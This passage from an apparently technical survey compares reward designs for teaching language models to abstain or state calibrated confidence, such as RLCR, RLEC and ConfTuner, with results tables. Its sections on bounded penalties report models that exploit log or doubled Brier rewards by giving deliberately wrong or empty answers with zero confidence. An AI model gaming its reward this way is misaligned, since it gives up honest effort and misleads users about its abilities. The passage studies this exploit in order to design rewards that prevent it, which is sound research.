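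On open-ended mathematics, Granite had the opposite problem and never abstained after training. It had initially written "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. Fine-tuning it first on examples with "I don't know" as the answer produced abstentions but greatly lowered the average reward. With an abstention reward of −0.5, one such model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%, for an average reward of −0.11. The model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, for an average of 0.32.

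### Proposed repairs

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard each question is from the group of sampled responses. If n_c of the attempted answers are right and n_w are wrong, the estimate of η is p̂ = n_c/(n_c + n_w). Changing the abstention reward to 1 − 2p̂ would also change the group's average and weaken the signal for right answers. TIAR therefore keeps the +1, 0, −1 reward, normalizes as usual, and then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score of each abstention. With one right answer and three wrong ones, p̂ is 0.25 and each abstention gains 0.5.

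TIAR leaves the threshold at 0.5, although Pan and colleagues present it as a remedy for a threshold that stays there however difficult the question is. The added term changes sign at p̂ = 0.5, as the original preference does, so it only strengthens the push on both sides. A threshold should in any case depend on how serious an error would be, and η already accounts for the question's difficulty.

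The gains were small, and Pan and colleagues trained each model once, for 20 steps. With Llama, TIAR had a better abstention F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the plain reward on 17 of 31 test sets. The abstract reports that TIAR had the best F1 scores in five of six categories. But with Llama, it had the best or joint-best score on two of the six representative datasets, and with Qwen on three.

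Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and training rewards both accuracy and a good Brier score. The system applies the abstention threshold only after training. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the system answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. An earlier attempt that sampled the threshold t during training had failed, which they attribute partly to GRPO's normalization. In a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the normalized scores are +1 and −1 at every t. The scores depend on the penalty only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

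Their method, RLEC, subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Without the division, questions with high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. At b = 1, the rewards are 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. With b fixed at 0, abstention rates fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds. The weak result of Mohamadi and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since their algorithm also omitted the division but left the large penalties unscaled.

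As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RLEC rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the requested 90%. The shortfall was largest on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions where the model could answer fewer than 5% correctly.

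Training over many thresholds also recovers much of the information about η that a fixed threshold discards. A model that followed every threshold t perfectly would reveal η, because it would switch from answering to abstaining at t = η. With b = 1, averaging the reward over all t gives the same mix of accuracy and Brier penalty as ECUAS₁, with the switching point as the confidence.

### Learned abstention against calibrated selection

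A developer can also leave the model unchanged and show only answers whose calibrated confidence exceeds t. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. They scored a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, and trained on TriviaQA. They tested on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, another factual question set.

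Four versions of the model were trained to abstain, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 stated in the prompts. Version A compared responses in groups of four and version B in groups of eight, and both kept one threshold per question. Version C showed each question with all three thresholds. Version D did the same, but its reward always used a threshold of 0.75. Training did not divide by the standard deviation in any version.

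For selection, the original model wrote one answer per question. One filter used the model's P(True), recalibrated with Platt scaling on 500 TriviaQA questions. The other used a learned selector, a copy of the model fine-tuned with cross-entropy on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer was right. The selector was recalibrated in the same way. The table gives averages over three runs of each trained system and over two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85.

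| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage (%) | Selective risk (%) | NQ-Open score | Coverage (%) | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.279 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
| Learned abstention, A | −0.009 | 27.5 | 28.7 | −0.038 | 12.8 | 55.6 |
| Learned abstention, B | −0.001 | 31.0 | 25.7 | −0.036 | 12.5 | 54.1 |
| Learned abstention, C | 0.009 | 27.6 | 22.1 | −0.023 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
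| Learned abstention, D | −0.027 | 46.3 | 31.0 | −0.077 | 23.4 | 58.5 |
| Raw P(True) | −0.075 | 71.0 | 35.7 | −0.229 | 50.7 | 70.4 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2 | 23.0 | −0.031 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
| Calibrated selector | 0.042 | 30.9 | 14.5 | −0.012 | 9.5 | 43.0 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

The selector did best on TriviaQA, where its advantage over calibrated P(True) was 0.018, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026. On NQ-Open, no method beat always abstaining. In a smaller test with 200 questions from each dataset, version C had the best score of the four trained versions at all six thresholds.

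| Dataset and method | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, version C | 0.039 | 0.026 | −0.008 | −0.033 | −0.037 | −0.048 |
| TriviaQA, calibrated P(True) | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA, calibrated selector | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| NQ-Open, version C | 0 | −0.006 | −0.018 | −0.018 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| NQ-Open, calibrated P(True) | −0.070 | −0.065 | −0.029 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
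| NQ-Open, calibrated selector | 0.001 | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 | −0.003 |

On TriviaQA, both calibrated filters beat learned abstention at every threshold. On NQ-Open, version C beat calibrated P(True) at the three lowest thresholds and the selector at 0.65, though by a margin too small to mean much.

Learned abstention lost at high thresholds mainly because it barely responded to them. Between t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, version C's coverage on the full TriviaQA test fell by only 2 percentage points, about the same drop as for version D, whose reward ignored the stated threshold. Version C was right on about 78% of the questions it answered, so its average reward for answering was positive at 0.65 but negative at 0.85. Terven and colleagues point to one possible cause. If every response in a group is an answer, raising t lowers all their rewards equally, and subtracting the group's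 average reward removes the change.

Better calibration and better discrimination each raised the filters' scores. Recalibrating P(True) left its AUROC at 0.779 but raised the TriviaQA score by 0.099, because the raw confidences were far too high for the thresholds. The selector, with an AUROC of 0.852, added another 0.018. Refitting the P(True) scores on the selector's 8,000 marked answers brought no gain, so this improvement came from the selector's better ranking of answers. At t = 0.85, calibrated P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21% with an error rate of 11.3%.

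These results allow only a limited comparison of the two approaches. Learned abstention used 504 training questions and the selector used 2,000, although each reinforcement-learning run took about three times as long. Results also varied widely between runs of the same version, and the planned statistical tests did not compare learned abstention directly with selection.

### Whether to train the decision directly

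The case for direct training is that it optimizes the loss that matters, without refining confidence estimates in ways that cannot change a decision. The model can also adapt its answers to the penalty, and it needs no separate filter.

Mohamadi and colleagues support this by comparing direct training with RLCR on mathematics questions. RLCR trains a model to state its confidence, using a reward for right answers combined with a Brier penalty. The researchers kept RLCR's answers only when the stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ). Direct training scored higher at every penalty above zero, by 1.5 points per 100 questions at λ = 1 and by 18.6 at λ = 10. He and colleagues also compared RLEC with thresholded RLCR. RLEC's average score was higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236) but lower with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.214 against 0.235).

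Neither comparison recalibrated RLCR's stated confidence, the step that helped most in the tests by Terven and colleagues. Judging by the figures of Mohamadi and colleagues, recalibration would probably have narrowed the gap between RLCR and direct training. At λ = 10, RLCR scored 16.7 points per 100 questions with their threshold of 0.91. With 0.83, their threshold for λ = 5, it would have scored 22.9 at the same penalty, cutting the gap from 18.6 points to about 12. At λ = 2, using the threshold for λ = 1 would have cut the gap from 4.4 points to about 1. Direct training would still have scored higher, but it used a separate model for each penalty, while RLCR used one model for all of them.

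The argument against rewarding abstention at a fixed threshold is that the model is hard to adjust afterwards. Changing the penalty requires another training run unless the model reliably follows a stated threshold, and training can collapse without any warning in the reward curve. If the questions change, a model that outputs only an answer or an abstention has no confidence score to refit and would need further training. The selector does have such a score. On NQ-Open at t = 0.85, 34% of its released answers were wrong, more than twice the 15% that the threshold allows, but its AUROC was still 0.787, so a few hundred marked NQ-Open answers could be enough to refit its confidence.

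## Rewarding stated confidence with a proper scoring rule

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to state a confidence p with every answer. A separate rule then defers the question whenever p is below t = 1 − c, so users with different values of c can share the same model and change only the threshold. The reward must favour both giving the best answer and stating an honest confidence in it. Some proper scoring rules, when added to a reward for right answers, make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice.

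### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of where it could be wrong, and ends with a number from 0 to 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (p − y)².

This equals 1 minus the answer's ECUAS₁ score, so RLCR in effect trains the model on the cost of deferral averaged over every c.

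If the answer has a probability η of being right, the expected reward is

η² − (p − η)².

Both parts of Damani and colleagues' theorem follow from this. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when p = η. That reward is η², so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. For example, an answer with η = 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and one with η = 0.3 earns 0.09.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the correct answer was often uncertain. The table gives results on standard HotpotQA questions and averages over six other sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions.

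| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Other sets, accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, stated | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
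| RLCR, stated | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. When the model skipped the written analysis at test time, ECE was 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The best source of confidence depends on whether it is judged by ECE or AUROC. On HotpotQA, token probability had the highest AUROC, although its ECE was twelve times that of RLCR. Recalibration could correct the scale of the token probabilities. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was only 0.67.

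CommonsenseQA, one of the six other sets, is an extreme case. All the models got about 90% of its questions right. The model trained for correctness alone always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, which gave it an ECE of 0.09. Its AUROC was 0.50, meaning its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR had a higher ECE, 0.30, but a better AUROC, 0.73.

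### Why the penalty must be bounded

The reward for correctness is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Its accuracy was 0, but its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.

Now suppose a right answer earns λ and S(p, y) is any proper penalty. As η rises, the expected reward of an honest answer changes at the rate

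λ − [S(η, 1) − S(η, 0)].

Better answers always earn more only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score, the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough.

With λ = 1 and the log score, an honest answer with a chance η = 0.5 of being right earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0. The average reward for an honest answer is lowest at η = 0.27, where it is −0.31, and stays below 0 until η = 0.65, so the model earns more by being deliberately wrong when its chance of being right is below 0.65.

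Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task in which the model saw up to five random draws and predicted the next. The model could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. When trained with the log score, it did so almost every time and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% when trained with the Brier score. This failure did not occur on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

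*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the problem on ordinary questions too. It also gives a simpler test for rewards that are already proper. Such a reward passes if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as confidence approaches 0. RLCR's reward passes because both earn 0 at that point. If the Brier penalty counts double, the reward is still bounded but fails, because a right answer at confidence 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

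The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with two source paragraphs removed at random. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Wrong on purpose pays if η is below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | never | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier | never | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
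| Correctness and double Brier | 0.50 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and log | 0.65 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness and log, divided by 5.3 | never | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

The double Brier penalty lowered accuracy by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. The last reward is safe because the model could not state a confidence below 1/202, which limits the log penalty.

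The effect varied greatly between datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the double Brier and undivided log rewards reduced accuracy from 39–53% to almost zero. On BigMath, the double Brier reward lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Tan and colleagues do not establish what determines whether a model finds the exploit.

### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

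In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model that could adjust when it abstains to match any threshold. They first put the threshold in the prompt. For each training question, they drew t uniformly between 0 and 1, told the model the scoring rule, and gave it 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

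The value of t had little effect on the resulting 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's behavior. The model abstained too often even at t = 0, where guessing carries no penalty, and was often less accurate there than a model trained for correctness alone. At t = 1, it still gave some wrong answers. The ratio of right to wrong answers did not rise with t.

Wu and colleagues blame a noisy optimization problem. The penalty's average over uniform t is infinite, which supports their explanation. GRPO's normalization may also have contributed, and He and colleagues blame it for a similar failure.

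The solution was to take the confidence threshold t out of the prompt. The model states a confidence p, a separate rule replaces its answer with an abstention if p is below t, and the reward is averaged over t. To keep the average bounded, the reward at each threshold is rescaled to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Averaging over uniform t gives 2py − p², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This equals RLCR's reward.

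Their second reward gives more weight to extreme thresholds, in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)) for t between a small number ε and 1 − ε. The average is

R = [y · log(p/ε) + (1 − y) · log((1 − p)/(1 − ε))] / L, where L = log((1 − ε)/ε).

Any stated confidence p outside the range from ε to 1 − ε is first moved to the nearest end. Apart from a constant, the reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the log score divided by L. Within the allowed range, the difference S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for the log score is at most L. Dividing by L makes it at most 1, which is the most that a reward of 1 for correctness can offset. With ε = 0.01, for example, an honest 50% answer earns 0.35 on average, and a deliberately wrong one earns at most 0.

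A third source of confidence is the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic is a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's squared error is the Brier score, and its output at the last token estimates the probability that the answer is right without the model having to state a number.

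### Hard mathematics problems

Wu and colleagues trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and used several metrics. Accuracy is the share of right answers when the model answers everything. Smoothed ECE (smECE) replaces the bins of ordinary ECE with an average over nearby confidences. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the number of right answers per wrong answer among those the system gives. SNR gain compares this ratio over all thresholds with the ratio at t = 0:

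SNR gain = log [ (average share answered right / average share answered wrong) / (share right at t = 0 / share wrong at t = 0) ],

where both averages are over uniform t. The formula simplifies. An answer with confidence p survives every threshold up to p, so it counts with weight p in the averages, and

SNR gain = log (average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers).

BeyondAIME consists of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME, an American mathematics competition. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the average loss per question for uniform c. This equals half the Brier score plus half the error rate. Deferring every question would give an average loss of 0.50.

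| Model | Accuracy | smECE | Brier score | AUROC | SNR gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.680 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.706 | 0.207 | 0.26 |
| o4-mini | 0.527 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.738 | 0.515 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.544 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.699 | 0.071 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 4B, untrained | 0.291 | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.715 | 0.084 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 4B, correctness reward | 0.361 | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.786 | 0.101 | 0.58 |
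| Qwen 4B, Brier reward | 0.395 | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.902 | 0.802 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 4B, log reward | 0.364 | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.854 | 1.097 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 4B, critic | 0.387 | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.881 | 1.202 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and the small Brier-trained model have similar calibration errors, but the Brier-trained model separates its right answers from its wrong ones much better. GPT-5 is still better for the average user because it solves far more problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro also solves more problems than the Brier-trained model, but it is worse for the average user because it states high confidence in its wrong answers.

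On AIME itself, the trained models rank differently by calibration error than by SNR gain. The last column, again calculated from the published figures, gives the number of right answers per wrong answer over all thresholds.

| Test and reward | Accuracy | smECE | AUROC | SNR gain | Right per wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, correctness | 0.705 | 0.223 | 0.877 | 0.205 | 2.9 |
| 2024, Brier | 0.755 | 0.032 | 0.955 | 1.153 | 9.8 |
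| 2024, log | 0.701 | 0.075 | 0.894 | 1.320 | 8.8 |
| 2024, critic | 0.702 | 0.070 | 0.909 | 1.051 | 6.7 |
| 2025, correctness | 0.608 | 0.301 | 0.886 | 0.213 | 1.9 |
| 2025, Brier | 0.621 | 0.077 | 0.951 | 1.097 | 4.9 |
| 2025, log | 0.638 | 0.084 | 0.900 | 1.352 | 6.8 |
| 2025, critic | 0.627 | 0.042 | 0.938 | 1.105 | 5.1 |

On the 2024 problems, the Brier-trained model had the lower calibration error (0.032 against 0.075), but the log-trained model had the larger SNR gain (1.320 against 1.153). The gain is relative to each model's own starting point, and the Brier-trained model had more right answers per wrong one both before and after abstention. Its confidence also ranked answers better as measured by AUROC, despite its smaller gain. On the 2025 problems, the log-trained model had both the larger gain and more right answers per wrong one. Each year's competition has only 30 problems,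 so neither year's result is firm.

SNR gain also doesn't penalize deferring. A model with an average confidence of 0.9 in right answers and 0.3 in wrong ones has the same gain as one with averages of 0.09 and 0.03, although the second would defer on almost every question at most thresholds. The measure doesn't reward honesty either. Suppose half the questions have η = 0.7 and half have η = 0.3. Reporting these probabilities gives a gain of 0.32, but reporting 0 for the harder half raises it to 0.85.

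### Confidence in single steps

Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of its final solution. Only the final answers had labels, so they combined the step confidences into one number and applied the Brier reward to that.

Multiplying the confidences leaves individual steps overconfident. Ten steps at 0.8 each give a product of 0.11, which is suitably low for a wrong solution, but every step still looks fairly likely to be correct. Taking the minimum instead gives 0.11 only if at least one step has that confidence. The critic did not help, because its value fell where the model detected a contradiction rather than at the earlier mistake that caused it.

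GPT-5 judged whether each step in the BeyondAIME solutions was right.

| Model | Accuracy of steps | smECE | AUROC | SNR gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.891 | 0.130 | 0.719 | 0.019 |
| Qwen 4B, untrained | 0.558 | 0.456 | 0.617 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 4B, product | 0.497 | 0.311 | 0.741 | 0.183 |
| Qwen 4B, minimum | 0.537 | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.301 |

Gemini had half the calibration error of the best Qwen model but almost no SNR gain. Its gain of 0.019 means its average confidence was only 2% higher in right steps than in wrong ones, so a confidence threshold would do little to remove its errors. Its calibration error was low because its confidence was high on nearly every step and 89% of its steps were right. A user who accepted every Gemini step would still see about eight right steps for each wrong one, compared with fewer than two from the Qwen model even after filtering over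 all thresholds.

### Transfer to factual questions

The same models, trained only on mathematics, then answered SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Abstention accuracy is the share of questions on which the system either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | smECE | AUROC | SNR gain | Abstention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
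| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.498 | 0.729 |
| Grok-4 | 0.492 | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.147 | 0.551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.545 | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.547 |
| Qwen 4B, untrained | 0.062 | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.066 | 0.142 |
| Qwen 4B, Brier reward | 0.058 | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.411 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 4B, critic | 0.031 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.211 | 0.236 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects and does not depend on factual knowledge. The Brier-trained model improved greatly, and its calibration error matched Gemini's, though not Grok-4's. But it was right on only 5.8% of the questions, so abstaining on all of them would have given an abstention accuracy of 0.942. Its actual abstention accuracy was 0.540, which means that on at least 40% of the questions it gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5 or higher. Some ability to rank answers transferred,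 but the model's confidence remained far too high.

### A Brier loss over confidence tokens

Reinforcement learning has to sample a confidence and score it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead use ordinary fine-tuning. After the model has written an answer, they read the probability qᵢ it gives to each number i from 0 to 100 as its next token, and minimise

Σᵢ qᵢ · (y − i/100)².

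This is the expected Brier score of a confidence drawn from those probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to η. Scoring only the average of the numbers would not achieve this, because it lacks the token-level loss's penalty for spread. If η = 0.5, a model that stated 0 half the time and 100 half the time would have the right average, but every confidence it stated would be wrong.

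The answer is already fixed when the loss is computed, so the gradient does not reward the model for switching to a wrong answer, and the method needs no separate reward for correctness. Training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions took four minutes.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | Average ECE on five sets | Average AUROC on five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
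| Qwen 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Training with the same loss and data brought Llama close to calibration but left Qwen with an ECE of 0.42 on the dataset it was trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a proper loss does not ensure calibration, which also depends on the data, the model and the optimization.

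They also had GPT-4o revise the 100 to 400 answers in which Llama was least confident. Choosing these answers by Llama's fine-tuned confidences instead of its original ones raised accuracy by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and 5.5% on TruthfulQA. Because the number of answers was fixed, the choice depended only on how the confidences ranked them, so the gain came from better discrimination, not from the lower ECE.

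### The optimum and what training reached

A model that maximizes a strictly proper reward that also passes the test for correctness gives its best answer with p = η, so Chow's rule makes the best decision for every c. The Brier reward also limits the extra loss when the model is only near the optimum. If p and η are on opposite sides of t, the wrong decision raises the expected loss by |η − t|, which is at most |p − η|. For a given set of answers, the average extra loss per question is therefore at most the square root of the average shortfall in reward, whatever c is. For example, an average shortfall of 0.01 adds at most 0.10. Nobody can measure the shortfall, because η is unknown.

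Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, independently retrained models with RLCR and with the stepwise form of behavioural calibration. They trained every model on mathematics. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests and six tests on other subjects.

| Model and reward | Mathematics, accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Other subjects, accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness | 56.9 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 47.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
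| Qwen2.5-7B, behavioural calibration | 54.8 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 47.0 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 46.0 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 47.3 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness | 66.6 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47.2 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, behavioural calibration | 66.0 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 51.4 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
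| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Both proper rewards roughly halved ECE on mathematics, but it remained between 0.16 and 0.23. With the older Qwen model, behavioural calibration was no better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, so its lower ECE would not have helped a system choose which questions to defer. RLCR also lowered a DeepSeek-distilled Llama model's accuracy on mathematics by seven percentage points.

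Lee and Lee's RL-ARC asks for a second confidence, r, in the reasoning. It adds a penalty to RLCR's reward, proportional to (p − r)² for right answers and to r² for wrong ones. This reward is no longer proper for p. With both penalties at full weight, an answer with η = 0.5 earns the highest expected reward at p = 0.4. RL-ARC still had a lower ECE than RLCR in all four comparisons, probably because its incentive to state lower confidence offset some of the overconfidence that remained after training.

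Tan and colleagues found that strictly proper rewards also differ in the calibration errors that remain after training. The Brier reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally, while other rewards penalize one more heavily. In tests on three small models, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less of it.

The harshest of these rewards gives p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. It is the uniform average, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues had found that this threshold-based reward failed when the prompt stated t. The averaged reward is strictly proper and never favours a deliberately wrong answer, but training with it reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems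 from 53% to 33%.

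## Eleven small models with low calibration error and weak deferral

A low ECE does not guarantee good deferral. In a small example, half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right (η = 0.9) and the other half a 50% chance (η = 0.5). The penalty for deferring is c = 0.2, so the threshold t is 0.8. The table compares three ways of reporting confidence in the same answers.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Cost at threshold 0.8 | Cost at the best threshold |
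|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 on easy, 0.85 on hard | 0.22 | 0.235 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 on easy, 0.5 on hard | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The constant report of 0.7 has an ECE of zero because the model is right on 70% of all questions. Since 0.7 is below the threshold, the user defers every question, for a loss of 0.20 each. Answering the easy half and deferring the rest would lower the average loss to 0.15, but no threshold can separate the two halves when every question has the same reported confidence.

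The overconfident report has the highest ECE and the worst Brier score. A user who trusts its probabilities answers every question and incurs a loss of 0.30. If the user sets the threshold at 0.9, they answer only the easy half of the questions and the loss is 0.15, the same as with the true probabilities. But finding that threshold requires labelled examples.

### What a low ECE guarantees

ECE does limit one kind of loss. Let a be the share of right answers among those with confidence p. A user who sees only p can do no better than to answer when a is above t, at a cost of 1 − a, and defer otherwise, at a cost of c. Comparing p itself with t leads to a different choice only if p and a lie on opposite sides of t. The extra cost is then

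|(1 − a) − c| = |t − a|.

Because t lies between a and p, this is at most |p − a|. Averaging over all answers gives

cost of thresholding p − cost of the best use of p ≤ average of |p − a|.

The right-hand side is the ECE without bins. For the overconfident report it is 0.22, and the extra loss is 0.15. All of the extra loss comes from the hard half, because in the easy half 0.99 and 0.9 are both above the threshold. The easy half still adds 0.045 to the ECE.

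*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves the exact version of this result for any choice between two actions. Other work extends the bound to all decisions with limited payoffs. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states it with a factor of one, and *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) cites it with a factor of two. The proof above shows that a factor of one is enough for deferral.

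Conversely, according to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), confidences are perfectly calibrated if and only if no user, whatever their loss function, could gain by changing the action they take at any confidence level. So any gap between p and a harms a user whose threshold falls inside it.

The guarantee holds for the unbinned error, which a published ECE can understate. In an earlier example, a bin had zero ECE even though half its answers had confidence 0.82 and were right only 72% of the time. At c = 0.2, a user accepts those answers and loses an average of 0.28 on each, when deferring would lose 0.20. Averaged over all questions in the bin, the extra loss is 0.04 per question.

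A more serious limitation is that the bound compares two uses of the same confidence and ignores how informative that confidence is. The constant report meets the bound perfectly, yet costs 0.05 more than the true probabilities because it groups easy and hard questions together. If G is the variance of η among answers with confidence p, Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this grouping adds at most

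½ · (√(G + (a − t)²) − |a − t|).

For the constant report, G is 0.04 and a is 0.1 below t, so the limit is 0.062, close to the actual loss of 0.05. The limit is largest when a equals t, so hidden differences between questions matter most when the model's accuracy is close to the user's threshold.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tested whether ECE predicts the benefit of recalibration, using six pretrained models, 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds. ECE predicted the benefit very poorly. An estimate based on |t − a|, counting only answers with p and a on opposite sides of the threshold t, predicted it well (r² = 0.88).

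### Why recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged

Let recalibration replace each confidence p with g(p), where g is strictly increasing. The answers with p ≥ τ are exactly those with g(p) ≥ g(τ). Because g preserves the order of the confidences, any threshold on g(p) also has a threshold on p that selects the same answers. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which answers are selected, so the risk–coverage curve stays the same. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't change either.

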